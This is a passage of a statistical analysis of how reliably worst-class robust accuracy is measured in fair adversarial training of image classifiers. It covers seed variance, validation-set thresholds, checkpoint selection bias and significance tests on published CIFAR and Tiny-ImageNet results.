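Pethick and colleagues trained their baseline and CFOL three times each on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy over the three runs.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Baseline | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all classes | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.1 |
| Worst 20 per cent of classes | 25.4 ± 4.3 | 33.9 ± 4.0 |
| Worst class | 20.7 ± 2.5 | 30.8 ± 5.2 |

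The overall averages vary between seeds as Jordan would predict. With 10,000 images, the image-sampling error is 0.5 points. If 40 per cent of its variance is run-specific, as in Jordan's data, seeds would differ by about 0.3 points even if every model were equally good.

For the worst class, by contrast, the total image-sampling error, including the shared part, is only 1.3 points for the baseline and 1.5 for CFOL. If nothing else separated the runs, three seeds would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points or more about 2 per cent of the time, and 5.2 or more only a few times in a million. So the seeds evidently produced models that differed in how well they protected the weakest class, although their averages were nearly identical.

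Averaging over the two weakest classes did not make the results steadier. Averaging over weak classes reduces sampling noise, but it may not reduce training variation if their accuracies rise and fall together.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The 95 per cent interval for a standard deviation estimated from three normally distributed results extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Pethick and colleagues also varied the share of training images that CFOL draws evenly from all classes. At shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the standard deviation of the worst-class score was 3.3, 1.4 and 5.2 points, with no clear pattern. The table also does not establish that CFOL is less stable than the baseline. If both methods had the same true spread, two estimated standard deviations as different as 2.5 and 5.2 would occur about 39 per cent of the time.

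The means are uncertain too. With three runs, a 95 per cent interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, because the multiplier is 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96, and $4.3/\sqrt3 \approx 2.5$. For CFOL's worst class, the interval is 18 to 44 per cent. Work on ordinary image recognition has the same problem. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), three variants of a system had mean accuracies within 0.14 points of each other over three seeds, but the interval for one of the differences ran from −1.8 to 1.7 points. The paper rightly does not call the variants equivalent.

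### Which source is larger

The CIFAR-10 results suggest a training standard deviation of between 2.5 and 5 points for a weak class. The next table combines each of these two values with image sampling noise, for a single training run and a class chosen in advance whose mean true rate is 20 per cent.

| Test images per class | Image-sampling error (points) | Total error if training SD is 2.5 | Image share of variance | Total error if training SD is 5 | Image share of variance |
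|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (CIFAR-10) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 20% | 5.2 | 6% |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 72% | 6.4 | 39% |
| 50 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 5.7 | 6.2 | 84% | 7.5 | 56% |

The two sources are equal when

$$n=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

which is 256 images for a training standard deviation of 2.5 points and 64 for one of 5. Training variation therefore dominates on CIFAR-10 and image sampling on Tiny-ImageNet, while CIFAR-100 could go either way.

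The ranking on Tiny-ImageNet is less certain than it appears in the table, because the figures for variation between training runs come from a dataset with ten classes. Rates for classes with true rates near zero also can't vary as much. For a class at 2 per cent, the image-sampling error on 50 images is 2.0 points, and a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs would be implausible.

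The balance between training variance and sampling variance depends on the size of the test set, so findings from other fields do not carry over directly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a language model was retrained with different seeds, training variance was roughly twice as large as sampling variance. According to the paper, the error bar researchers usually quote leaves out variation between runs. For a class with 50 test images, sampling error is the larger of the two, and an error bar over seeds leaves out the part of it that all runs share.

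### Fifteen models, the same test images

Because accuracy on a single class varies more than average accuracy, Lee and colleagues tested DAFA by training each method with three seeds and averaging the results over the last five epochs of each run, "effectively averaging over 15 models". On CIFAR-10, this gave worst-class scores of 21.3 ± 1.2 per cent for TRADES and 30.5 ± 1.0 per cent for DAFA.

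The protocol protects against picking a lucky epoch, which the swings in *CFA* show to be a real danger. But the 15 models are not 15 independent runs. If seeds contribute a variance of $\sigma_s^2$ and epochs within a run add $\sigma_e^2$, the average has a training variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{15}$$

and the epoch term is larger than this if neighbouring epochs resemble each other.

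A similar design can measure how much seeds and epochs each contribute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components. It trained four variants with three seeds each and scored nine checkpoints per run. On two of the standard metrics, differences between variants accounted for only 9 and 10 per cent of the variance in scores, and seeds and checkpoints accounted for the rest.

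More models do not make the test images more representative. If $R$ independent runs face the same $n$ images, the variance of their mean score is

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{E[r(1-r)]}{n}\right)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{n}$$

The last term does not contain $R$. Eve and colleagues likewise note that retraining on a fixed split averages out the run-specific error but not the shared error.

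The table shows the actual standard error beside the one a researcher would calculate from the spread between runs. It assumes a mean true rate of 20 per cent, a training standard deviation of 2.5 points, and Jordan's 60 per cent for the shared part. That share comes from unattacked images and may differ under attack.

| Independent runs | 1,000 images: from seeds | 1,000 images: actual | 50 images: from seeds | 50 images: actual |
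|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.4 |

The error bar over seeds is nearly right with 1,000 images per class and three runs, but it is only a quarter of the correct size with 50 images per class and 15 runs. Running more seeds makes the mismatch worse, because the calculated error keeps shrinking while the actual error hardly changes.

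In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, Lee and colleagues report a very small error bar of this kind for CFA, whose worst-class score is 27.62 ± 0.04 per cent. Each of the 1,000 test images in the class contributes 0.1 points to the score, so the spread is less than half an image. The image-sampling error for that class is 1.4 points, 35 times as large. CFA's weight averaging makes the models from neighbouring epochs nearly identical, which may explain part of the small spread.

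Averaging worst-class scores over models also leaves the selection bias unchanged. If all 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes have a true rate of 20 per cent in every model, the mean of 15 worst-class scores has the same expected value as a single one, 6.2 per cent. Averaging each class over the models before taking the minimum reduces the bias somewhat, because it removes most of the run-specific noise. But if 60 per cent of the image-sampling variance is shared between models, the result is still more than 10 points too low.

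### Measuring the parts

A researcher who saves the result for every image under every seed can estimate how much the models truly differ. Jordan's formula starts with the variance of the class score over seeds and subtracts the run-specific image noise:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(p)=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seeds}}(\hat p)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seeds}}(s_i)\right)$$

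Here $s_i$ is 1 if a run's model classifies image $i$ correctly after the attack and 0 otherwise. If seeds affected each image independently, the two terms in the brackets would be equal on average. Any excess means some runs do better or worse on many images of the class at once.

Adding up the variances of single images does not give the full variance between training runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this method works for the randomness in a language model's answers, which is independent from question to question, but fails for training seeds, which affect many questions together. Estimating the remaining variance requires the scores of whole runs, and three runs are too few to estimate it well.

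*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a larger experiment of this kind to compare two designs of game-playing agent, each trained with 30 seeds and tested repeatedly on the same maps. It separates differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of particular seeds to do well on particular maps, and the randomness of repeated tests. If images replace maps, the first three correspond to training variation, the shared image error and the run-specific image error. The fourth would arise if an attack started from a random perturbation, because the model might then classify the same image correctly under one attempt and incorrectly under the next.

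### Testing on different images in each run

According to Eve and colleagues, the shared error falls only if the images in the test set change. In cross-validation, a researcher repeatedly divides the labelled data into training and test sets, trains a new model on each division and averages the scores. In Eve and colleagues' experiments on medical images and written reviews, 20 random divisions reduced evaluation noise by as much as multiplying the size of the test set by up to about 11.

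On Tiny-ImageNet, a researcher could pool each class's 550 training and test images, divide them into 11 groups of 50, and train 11 models, each tested on the one group left out of its training. Every labelled image would then serve once as a test image. For a class with a mean true rate of 20 per cent and a training standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error would be about 1.9 points if the errors in different groups are roughly independent. Testing eleven seeds on the same 50 images would take about as much computing and give a standard error of 4.6 points.

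Eleven rounds of adversarial training take a lot of compute, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with published ones from the official split. The scores also measure average performance across the models a method produces. Measuring how well one finished model handles teapots still requires more teapot images that the model has not trained on.

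## Choosing checkpoints and setting thresholds on a validation set

A training run of 200 epochs can leave 200 checkpoints, and the researcher has to choose one. Several of the fairer training methods also involve identifying, during training, which classes are doing badly. Both tasks require per-class scores on images outside the test set, and on Tiny-ImageNet those images have to come out of the 500 training images per class. Validation sets therefore tend to be small, and their sampling noise can change the trained model as well as its reported score. Figures without a named source come from direct calculation.

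### How class scores steer training

CFA, FRL and WAT all adjust training class by class, but they take their class scores from different data.

*CFA* uses the training images. After each epoch it takes the robust accuracy $t_k$ of class $k$ on those images and sets

$$\epsilon_k\leftarrow(\lambda_1+t_k)\,\epsilon,\qquad \beta_k\leftarrow(\lambda_2+t_k)\,\beta$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the perturbation limit for training on class $k$, $\beta_k$ is the weight of the TRADES penalty, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants. With $\lambda_1=0.5$ and the usual limit of 8/255, a class with 30 per cent training robustness gets a limit of 6.4/255, and one with 70 per cent gets 9.6/255. Hard classes are thus trained against a weaker attack, whereas FRL raises their limits. In the CFA experiments, limits above 8/255 made hard classes less robust at the best epochs and helped them only late in training,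 when the network had begun to overfit.

Training images are a sensible choice for this job because there are many of them. With 490 images of a Tiny-ImageNet class, a rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of 1.8 points, and an error of that size would move the limit by only 0.14/255. With ten validation images, the standard error would be 12.6 points and the limit would move by 1/255. However, the network has already learned from the training images, so $t_k$ is too high, perhaps by more for some classes than for others.

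CFA uses validation images only for its weight averaging. The final model is a running average $\bar\theta$ of the weights, and each epoch's weights $\theta$ enter it by the rule

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow0.85\,\bar\theta+0.15\,\theta\qquad\text{only if}\quad\min_k\hat p_k^{\,\text{val}}\ge h$$

where $\hat p_k^{\,\text{val}}$ is the robust accuracy of class $k$ on the validation set. On CIFAR-10 the threshold $h$ is 0.2 and the validation set is 2 per cent of each class, or 100 images. The example command in the published code, *Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has the same threshold.

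FRL relies much more on validation scores. Xu and colleagues split a class's robust error into clean error, the share of images the model gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right until the attack. They set a tolerance $\tau$ for how far either error may exceed the average over classes. After each round of training, the weight $\phi_k$ on a class's error changes by

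$$\phi_k\leftarrow\phi_k+0.05\,\big(R_k-\bar R-\tau\big)$$

where $R_k$ is the class's error on 300 validation images and $\bar R$ is the average. This version is called Reweight. Another version, Remargin, raises the perturbation limit of classes with high boundary error, up to 16/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for tolerances of 5 and 7 points. Standard adversarial training had an average of 43.6 per cent and a worst class of 17.3.

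| Version | Average, tolerance 5 (%) | Worst class, tolerance 5 (%) | Average, tolerance 7 (%) | Worst class, tolerance 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight | 42.4 | 26.7 | 46.0 | 24.8 |
| Remargin | 48.1 | 24.5 | 46.5 | 24.9 |
| Both | 47.3 | 30.5 | 46.2 | 29.8 |

The choice of tolerance made little difference to worst-class results. The largest change, 1.9 points, is about one standard error for a difference between two scores on 1,000 images each. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the looser tolerance gave the better worst-class result in two of the three versions.

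None of the six CIFAR-10 models stayed within its tolerances on the test set. The model that did best on its worst class had a tolerance of 5 points, but its highest per-class clean error was 9.8 points above average and its highest per-class boundary error was 8.8 points above. The tolerance is therefore better understood as a target used to adjust the weights than as a limit the model is guaranteed to meet.

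Noise alone can also make a class miss this target. Suppose all ten classes had a true boundary error of 45 per cent. With 300 validation images per class, at least one class would exceed the average by more than 5 points in about 30 per cent of validation sets, and by more than 7 points in about 5 per cent. Holding out the same 6 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet would give 30 images per class, and more than 50 of the 200 classes would then exceed the 5-point tolerance by chance.

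WAT keeps a running total of validation losses. Li and Liu set the weight of class $k$ after epoch $t$ to

$$w_k^{t+1}=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_k^{\text{val}}(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_j^{\text{val}}(f^i)\big)}$$

where $L_k^{\text{val}}(f^i)$ is the validation loss of class $k$ at epoch $i$, and $j=0$ stands for the average loss over all classes. They held out 300 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. With $\eta=0.1$, WAT raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 21.7 per cent for TRADES to 30.1, while the average fell from 48.6 to 46.0.

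This noise persists in running totals because every epoch uses the same validation images. If a class's measured validation loss is too high by $b$ in every epoch, then after $T$ epochs its weight relative to other classes is too large by a factor of $e^{\eta bT}$. Suppose the losses of single images have a standard deviation of 1, so a typical $b$ is $1/\sqrt n$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 100 epochs, the factor is 1.8 for 300 images, 6.2 for 30 and 24 for ten. In practice the error would be smaller, since a class with extra weight improves and its measured loss falls. But its loss has to fall by an extra $b$ before its weight stops growing relative to the others, so training still favours a class whose validation images happen to be hard.

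Li and Liu also prove a bound on the worst-class loss, but with each class evaluated at its own best epoch. They bound $\max_k\min_t L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)$, whereas a researcher who keeps one checkpoint needs a low $\min_t\max_k L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)$. If cats have a loss of 0.2 and dogs 0.8 at one epoch, and the reverse at the next, the bounded quantity is 0.2, but both checkpoints have a worst-class loss of 0.8. The difference matters in adversarial training, where the worst-class score can swing by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs.

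### How a threshold misfires

Worst-class accuracy swings between epochs, and CFA's averaging rule uses a threshold to keep the bad epochs out of the final model. This works modestly well on CIFAR-10. Compared with averaging every epoch, the threshold raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points for standard adversarial training (21.3 to 23.1 per cent), 0.9 for TRADES and 1.6 for FAT. Average accuracy over all classes fell by at most 0.3 points.

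With 100 images per class, a threshold of 0.2 still mostly removes very bad epochs and rarely separates mediocre ones from good ones. If the weakest class has a true rate of 25 per cent and the others are far above it, the checkpoint fails 10 per cent of the time. If the weakest class has a true rate of 15 per cent, the checkpoint passes 11 per cent of the time. The two epochs that *CFA* contrasts, with worst-class rates of 23.5 and 28.1 per cent, would pass about 83 and 97 per cent of the time.

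With more classes the same threshold can reject everything. If every class has a true rate $p$, all $K$ classes reach the threshold with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=\big(1-F(\lceil hn\rceil-1)\big)^{K}$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial probability for $n$ validation images and rate $p$. The table gives this probability for $h=0.2$ when every class has a true rate of 30 per cent, comfortably above the threshold.

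| Validation images per class | 10 classes (%) | 100 classes (%) | 200 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 66 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 91 | 41 | 17 |
| 300 | 99.97 | 99.7 | 99 |

With 50 validation images per class, a good ten-class model passes a worst-class robustness threshold two times in three, while an equally good 200-class model almost never passes. CFA holds out 2 per cent of CIFAR-10 for validation. Holding out the same share of Tiny-ImageNet would provide only ten validation images per class.

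With so few images, it matters whether a score equal to the threshold passes. The text of *CFA* requires the worst class to score above the threshold, while the algorithm also accepts a score equal to it. With 50 images and ten classes, the stricter rule lowers the pass rate from 66 to 44 per cent.

A rejected checkpoint has no effect on the average, so a threshold that is too high can ruin the result without any error message. The algorithm as written in *CFA* starts the average from the network's initial weights and returns those untrained weights if no checkpoint passes. If ten pass, the initial weights still make up $0.85^{10}$, or about 20 per cent, of the average. Checkpoints also tend to pass or fail together, because they are all tested on the same validation images. If one class has unusually hard images, most checkpoints can be rejected because of that class alone.

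### Setting the threshold from K and n

A researcher can choose the threshold by deciding which model it must not reject. Let $p_0$ be an acceptable true rate and $r$ the tolerated chance of rejecting a model whose classes are all at $p_0$. If a class needs at least $c$ survivors to pass, the condition is

$$\big(1-F(c-1)\big)^K\ge1-r\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(c-1)\le1-(1-r)^{1/K}\approx\frac rK$$

The threshold is $h=c/n$ for the largest $c$ that satisfies this. In the normal approximation,

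$$h\approx p_0-z_{r/K}\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

where $z_{r/K}$ is the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds with probability $r/K$. For $r=0.05$ it is 2.58 with 10 classes and 3.48 with 200. The number of classes therefore matters much less than the number of images: 20 times as many classes require only 1.8 times as many images per class to keep the same gap between $p_0$ and the threshold.

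The threshold also has to reject bad models. A model with one class whose true rate is low can pass only if that class passes, so the chance of a wrong pass depends almost entirely on that class's images. The table uses exact binomial counts with $p_0=30$ per cent and $r=0.05$. The last column gives the chance that a model passes the 200-class threshold when one class has a true rate of 10 per cent and the rest have 30 per cent.

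| Validation images per class | Threshold, 10 classes (%) | Threshold, 200 classes (%) | Wrongly admitted, 200 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | – |
| 50 | 14 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| 300 | 23.3 | 21.0 | under 0.1 |

With ten images per class, no threshold above zero works, because even a class with 30 per cent robust accuracy has every image misclassified under attack 2.8 per cent of the time. With 50 images per class, the threshold for 200 classes is low enough for the good model to pass, but the bad model also passes more than half the time. A worst-class threshold separates the two models reliably only with at least 100 images per class, and setting aside 100 per class would use a fifth of Tiny-ImageNet's training data.

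Theoretical guarantees contain a similar term for the number of classes. The bound that Pethick and colleagues prove for CFOL grows with the logarithm of $K$ because it has to hold for all classes at once. Li and Liu's bound on the true worst-class loss has no such logarithm because their proof applies a guarantee to each class separately and then takes the maximum. That would be enough for one fixed model, whose worst class is also fixed. But a bound that holds for all possible models at once has to divide the allowed failure probability among the classes, which adds the logarithm.

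### A threshold on the worst-fraction average

For Tiny-ImageNet, *CFA* applies the threshold to the average over the worst 20 per cent of classes instead of the single worst class, citing the extremely low worst-class scores and the 50 test images per class. This prevents much of the false rejection caused by sampling noise. If all 200 classes have a true rate of 30 per cent and 50 validation images each, the average of the 40 lowest scores has an expected value of 21.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Such a model passes a 20 per cent threshold in about 97 per cent of validation sets, compared with 0.03 per cent under the worst-class rule.

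The threshold still depends on the number of images, because the worst-fraction score keeps its downward bias. For classes with equal true rates $p_0$, a threshold on the worst 20 per cent that wrongly rejects about 5 per cent of the time is roughly

$$h_{0.2}\approx p_0-\Big(1.40+\frac{2.15}{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

The 1.40 is how far the lowest fifth of a normal distribution falls below the mean on average, in standard errors. The other term allows for random variation in the score and shrinks as classes are added, so this rule is easier to set with many classes, unlike the worst-class rule. But with ten images per class instead of 50, the same model's expected score falls from 21.2 to 11.1 per cent, and a threshold copied from a larger validation set would reject it every time.

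A single failing class barely changes a tail average, so a model with one class at zero and the other 199 at 30 per cent still passes the 20 per cent threshold about 83 per cent of the time. A researcher can add a second condition, that no class may have zero survivors. With 50 images per class, a class with a true rate of 30 per cent has no survivors in about two of every 100 million validation sets, so this check would almost never reject a good model. It would not suit current Tiny-ImageNet models, because many of their classes have true rates close to zero.

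Those low rates make it hard to set any threshold. In *CFA*'s Tiny-ImageNet experiments, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the worst-20-per-cent score under AutoAttack was between 4.9 and 5.5 per cent for the CFA models and 4.1 or 4.2 per cent for the same methods with plain weight averaging. The threshold of 0.2 used for CIFAR-10 would be too high here, and *CFA* does not state the value it used instead.

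*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reran CFA on CIFAR-100 with a threshold of 0.02 on the average of the worst 10 per cent of classes. If the rerun kept CFA's 2 per cent split, each class had ten validation images, so a checkpoint needed two correct images out of the 100 in the worst ten classes. A checkpoint could easily miss this threshold because many classes score zero by chance when they have only ten images. The finished ResNet-18 model averaged 31.2 per cent under PGD, with a normalised standard deviation of 0.563. A beta-binomial fit to those figures predicts that about 11 of the 100 classes would have none of their ten images classified correctly. The worst ten classes would then often all score zero, and the finished model would meet the threshold only about one time in five.

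### The best of many checkpoints

Suppose a researcher has 20 equally good checkpoints after training and reports the one with the highest score on some class. If the scores vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the highest is on average $1.87s$ above the true rate.

Sampling noise can favour one checkpoint over another only if they do not share it. In Jordan's data on different seeds, this unshared noise made up about 40 per cent of the image-sampling variance. If checkpoints behave similarly, then for a class with a true accuracy of 20 per cent, the unshared noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points with 1,000 images and 3.6 points with 50. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints would then overstate the class's accuracy by about 1.5 points with 1,000 images and 6.7 points with 50. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share more of their errors than different seeds do, which would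 make both overstatements smaller.

Checkpoints also differ in earnest, and the expected share of a checkpoint's lead that would survive on new images is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)+E[r(1-r)]/n}$$

where $r$ is now the share of checkpoints that classify an image correctly. If the true rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across checkpoints, about 91 per cent of the lead is real with 1,000 images and 33 per cent with 50. Selection on a small set still helps on average, but most of the apparent gain is luck.

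If the researcher selects a checkpoint on a validation set and then runs the test once, its test score for a class named in advance is unbiased, because the test images played no part in the choice. Selecting on the test set instead means publishing the highest test score, which is biased upward because the selection favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by sampling noise.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set biases the worst-class score upward, which works against the downward bias from taking the minimum over classes. Suppose there are 200 classes, each with a true rate of 20 per cent and 50 images, and the noise is independent between checkpoints. The expected worst-class score is 6.2 per cent for one checkpoint, 8.8 per cent for the best of 20 and 10.0 per cent for the best of 200. All are far below 20 per cent, but a paper that searches 200 checkpoints on the test set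 would seem to have a better method than a paper that tests only one.

Pethick and colleagues describe selecting checkpoints on the test set as common practice. They avoid it in their main experiments by using a validation set to decide when to stop training. However, they do select on the test set when comparing a larger CFOL network with published models that had been selected that way, so that the comparison is fair. CFOL's worst class scores 32.8 per cent, against 28.1 per cent for TRADES. Selecting both models on the test set removes some of the bias from the difference between their scores, but both scores are still too high as estimates. The bias cancels only if both searches covered similar numbers of checkpoints and the scores varied by similar amounts between checkpoints.

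Tuning can introduce the same bias. Pethick and colleagues chose each method's extra hyperparameters by worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For CFOL, four step sizes gave 27.0, 32.0, 30.0 and 28.5 per cent. For LCVaR, which trains on the average of the worst classes, five settings gave 15.9, 12.5, 18.9, 24.4 and 17.6 per cent. The highest scores, 32.0 and 24.4, match the test results in the main comparison. If these scores guided the choice, the published results contain some selection bias. When only the seed changed, CFOL's worst-class score had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With that much noise, the best of four equally good settings would score about 5 points too high on average. The actual bias was probably smaller, since CFOL averaged 30.8 per cent over three seeds, close to the published 32.0.

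CFA's reported "best" checkpoint has the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* uses the mean of these two numbers, which always selects the same checkpoint as the sum, but on CIFAR-100 it replaces the worst class with the worst 10 per cent of classes. Neither description of the experiments specifies whether the checkpoints were selected on validation or test images.

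This combined score gives the weak classes a lot of influence. On CIFAR-10, one more correct cat image adds 0.1 points to the worst-class score and 0.01 to the average, while one more correct truck adds only 0.01 to the average, so the cat image counts 11 times as much. With the worst 10 per cent of classes the ratio is again 11, whatever the number of classes. The score is a reasonable compromise when the weak classes have 1,000 images between them, but less so on a validation set with ten images per class, where the worst 10 per cent of CIFAR-100 classes have only 100.

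### Stopping on the average or on the worst class

To test how much the selection rule matters, Pethick and colleagues compared stopping training at the best average robust accuracy on the validation set with stopping at the best worst-class accuracy. The table gives the test results as average / worst 20 per cent / worst class. The FOL method reweights individual images instead of classes.

| Dataset | Method | Stopped on average (%) | Stopped on worst class (%) |
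|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 51.4 / 24.0 / 23.5 | 49.1 / 29.0 / 28.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CFOL | 50.1 / 33.0 / 32.0 | 49.4 / 33.4 / 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LCVaR | 51.7 / 26.8 / 24.4 | 51.3 / 24.8 / 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | FOL | 51.1 / 24.8 / 23.7 | 49.8 / 28.4 / 27.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.2 / 6.5 / 0 | 26.2 / 5.4 / 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CFOL | 25.2 / 7.7 / 4 | 24.8 / 7.9 / 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LCVaR | 28.7 / 6.9 / 0 | 26.3 / 6.1 / 1 |
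| CIFAR-100 | FOL | 27.2 / 6.3 / 0 | 25.5 / 6.0 / 2 |

On CIFAR-10, the new stopping rule alone raised the worst-class accuracy of standard adversarial training by 5.1 points and lowered its average accuracy by 2.3. CFOL's worst-class lead shrank from 8.5 points to 4.0, so more than half of the original lead depended on a selection rule that was not based on worst-class accuracy, which CFOL was designed to improve. The remaining 4.0 points are about two standard errors of image sampling and less than the standard deviation between CFOL's seeds. Pethick and colleagues conclude that early stopping on the worst class helps standard training but does not make it consistently competitive with CFOL. That conclusion is fair for these results, but the margin is much less certain than in the main comparison.

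On CIFAR-100 the rule did more harm than good for standard training. The number of correct images rose from zero to two out of 100 in the worst class, but fell from 129 to 108 out of 2,000 in the worst 20 classes. LCVaR and FOL show the same pattern. This is probably because a worst-class validation score stuck near zero barely helps distinguish better checkpoints from worse ones. Stopping on the average of several weak classes should be steadier, as Mussard and colleagues found when tuning on the worst three groups.

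### The cost of validation images

Each validation image is one fewer image to train on. On Tiny-ImageNet, holding out 10, 50 or 100 images per class removes 2, 10 or 20 per cent of the training data. For a class with 20 per cent robust accuracy, the standard errors of the validation estimate are then 12.6, 5.7 and 4.0 points. A researcher can use the held-out images to choose settings such as WAT's $\eta$ or FRL's tolerance and then retrain on all 500 images. This does not work for choosing a checkpoint, because the good and bad epochs will be different in the new training run.

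Skipping checkpoint selection can also lower robustness. *CFA* reports that, under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training had an average accuracy of 46.7 per cent and a worst-class accuracy of 20.1 per cent at the selected checkpoint, against 43.0 and 15.5 per cent at the last one. Part of that gap may be selection bias, but the 3.7-point fall in the average over 10,000 images is too large to be mainly luck, and it is consistent with the known tendency of adversarial training to overfit late in the run.

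Cross-validation gets more information out of the same images here too. If each of ten models holds out a different 50 of the 500 training images per class, every class has 500 validation results. For a class at 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs, the standard error of the pooled score is about 2 points. The worst-class threshold for 200 classes at 30 per cent would rise from 10 per cent with 50 images per class to 23 per cent with 500.

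Cross-validation requires ten training runs for every setting compared. The pooled scores describe models trained on 450 images per class, slightly fewer than the final model will have. Cross-validation can compare settings or training lengths, but it cannot show whether epoch 108 or epoch 110 of the final run is better. Weight averaging takes less computation and can make that choice matter little. With CFA's version on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy differed by less than 1 point between neighbouring epochs.

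## Comparing training methods and reporting the result

A paper on a new training method usually reports its results in a table of percentages, with the highest in bold. When each class has only 50 test images, converting the percentages back into numbers of images is a quick way to judge the table. Figures without a named source again come from direct calculation.

### Published results as image counts

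Pethick and colleagues compared CFOL with standard adversarial training on several datasets. The table gives the number of images each model classified correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the two models had the same true accuracy under this attack.

| Dataset | Classes | Standard training | CFOL | Difference (points) | p-value |
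|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Worst class | 235 of 1,000 | 320 of 1,000 | +8.5 | under 0.0001 |
| STL-10 | Worst class | 47 of 800 | 98 of 800 | +6.4 | under 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst class | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 | +4.0 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst 20% | 129 of 2,000 | 154 of 2,000 | +1.3 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 2,816 of 10,000 | 2,519 of 10,000 | −3.0 | under 0.0001 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Worst class | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
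| Tiny-ImageNet | Worst 20% | 89 of 2,000 | 147 of 2,000 | +2.9 | 0.0001 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All | 2,349 of 10,000 | 2,023 of 10,000 | −3.3 | under 0.0001 |

The p-values for the worst class on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet come from Fisher's exact test, and the others from the normal approximation. For the worst 20 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0445\times0.9555}{2000}+\frac{0.0735\times0.9265}{2000}}=0.74\ \text{points}$$

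so the gain of 2.9 points is 3.9 standard errors. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 the worst-class gain is also well beyond sampling noise. On CIFAR-100 neither measure of the weak classes shows a clear gain, while the fall in the average is unmistakable.

The single image in the Tiny-ImageNet worst-class row is slightly more informative than its p-value suggests, because CFOL's lowest score can be 1 out of 50 only if all 200 classes had at least one image classified correctly under attack. If the 40 weakest classes all had a true rate of 4.45 per cent, about four of them would be expected to have no such image. At 7.35 per cent, the expected number is 0.9, and there is a 41 per cent chance that all 40 have at least one. The worst-class figures are therefore roughly what the worst-20-per-cent figures would predict, and add little to them. The number of classes with no correctly classified images under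 each method would have been more useful.

Much of CFOL's gain on the weak classes comes from better accuracy without an attack. In the worst 20 per cent of classes, the number of unattacked images classified correctly rose from 345 under standard training to 537 under CFOL. If the weakest classes are mostly the same with and without the attack, the share of these images still classified correctly under attack hardly changed, from roughly 26 per cent (89 of 345) to 27 per cent (147 of 537).

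Pethick and colleagues say that CFOL improves the average accuracy of the 123 worst classes on Tiny-ImageNet. They are unlikely to have picked 123 in advance, and it is presumably the largest number of classes for which CFOL still comes out ahead. If so, the result describes this pair of models but doesn't test anything.

### What these tests leave out

The tests treat each group of classes as if it had been chosen beforehand, but each model's own results determined which 40 classes count as its worst, and the two models' lists may differ. Choosing classes this way biases the worst-20-per-cent score downward, and the bias is greater when classes are close together. CFOL seems to have brought the classes closer together, so its true gain on the weak classes is probably more than 2.9 points. The error in the standard error is a smaller problem. With 200 equal classes at 20 per cent, the same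 binomial formula gives 0.74 points for the worst-20-per-cent score, compared with an actual standard deviation of 0.6.

The tests also compare two models, whereas the paper's claim is about two methods. Pethick and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds only on CIFAR-10. Suppose the worst-20-per-cent score on Tiny-ImageNet varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point for each method. The standard error of the difference then becomes

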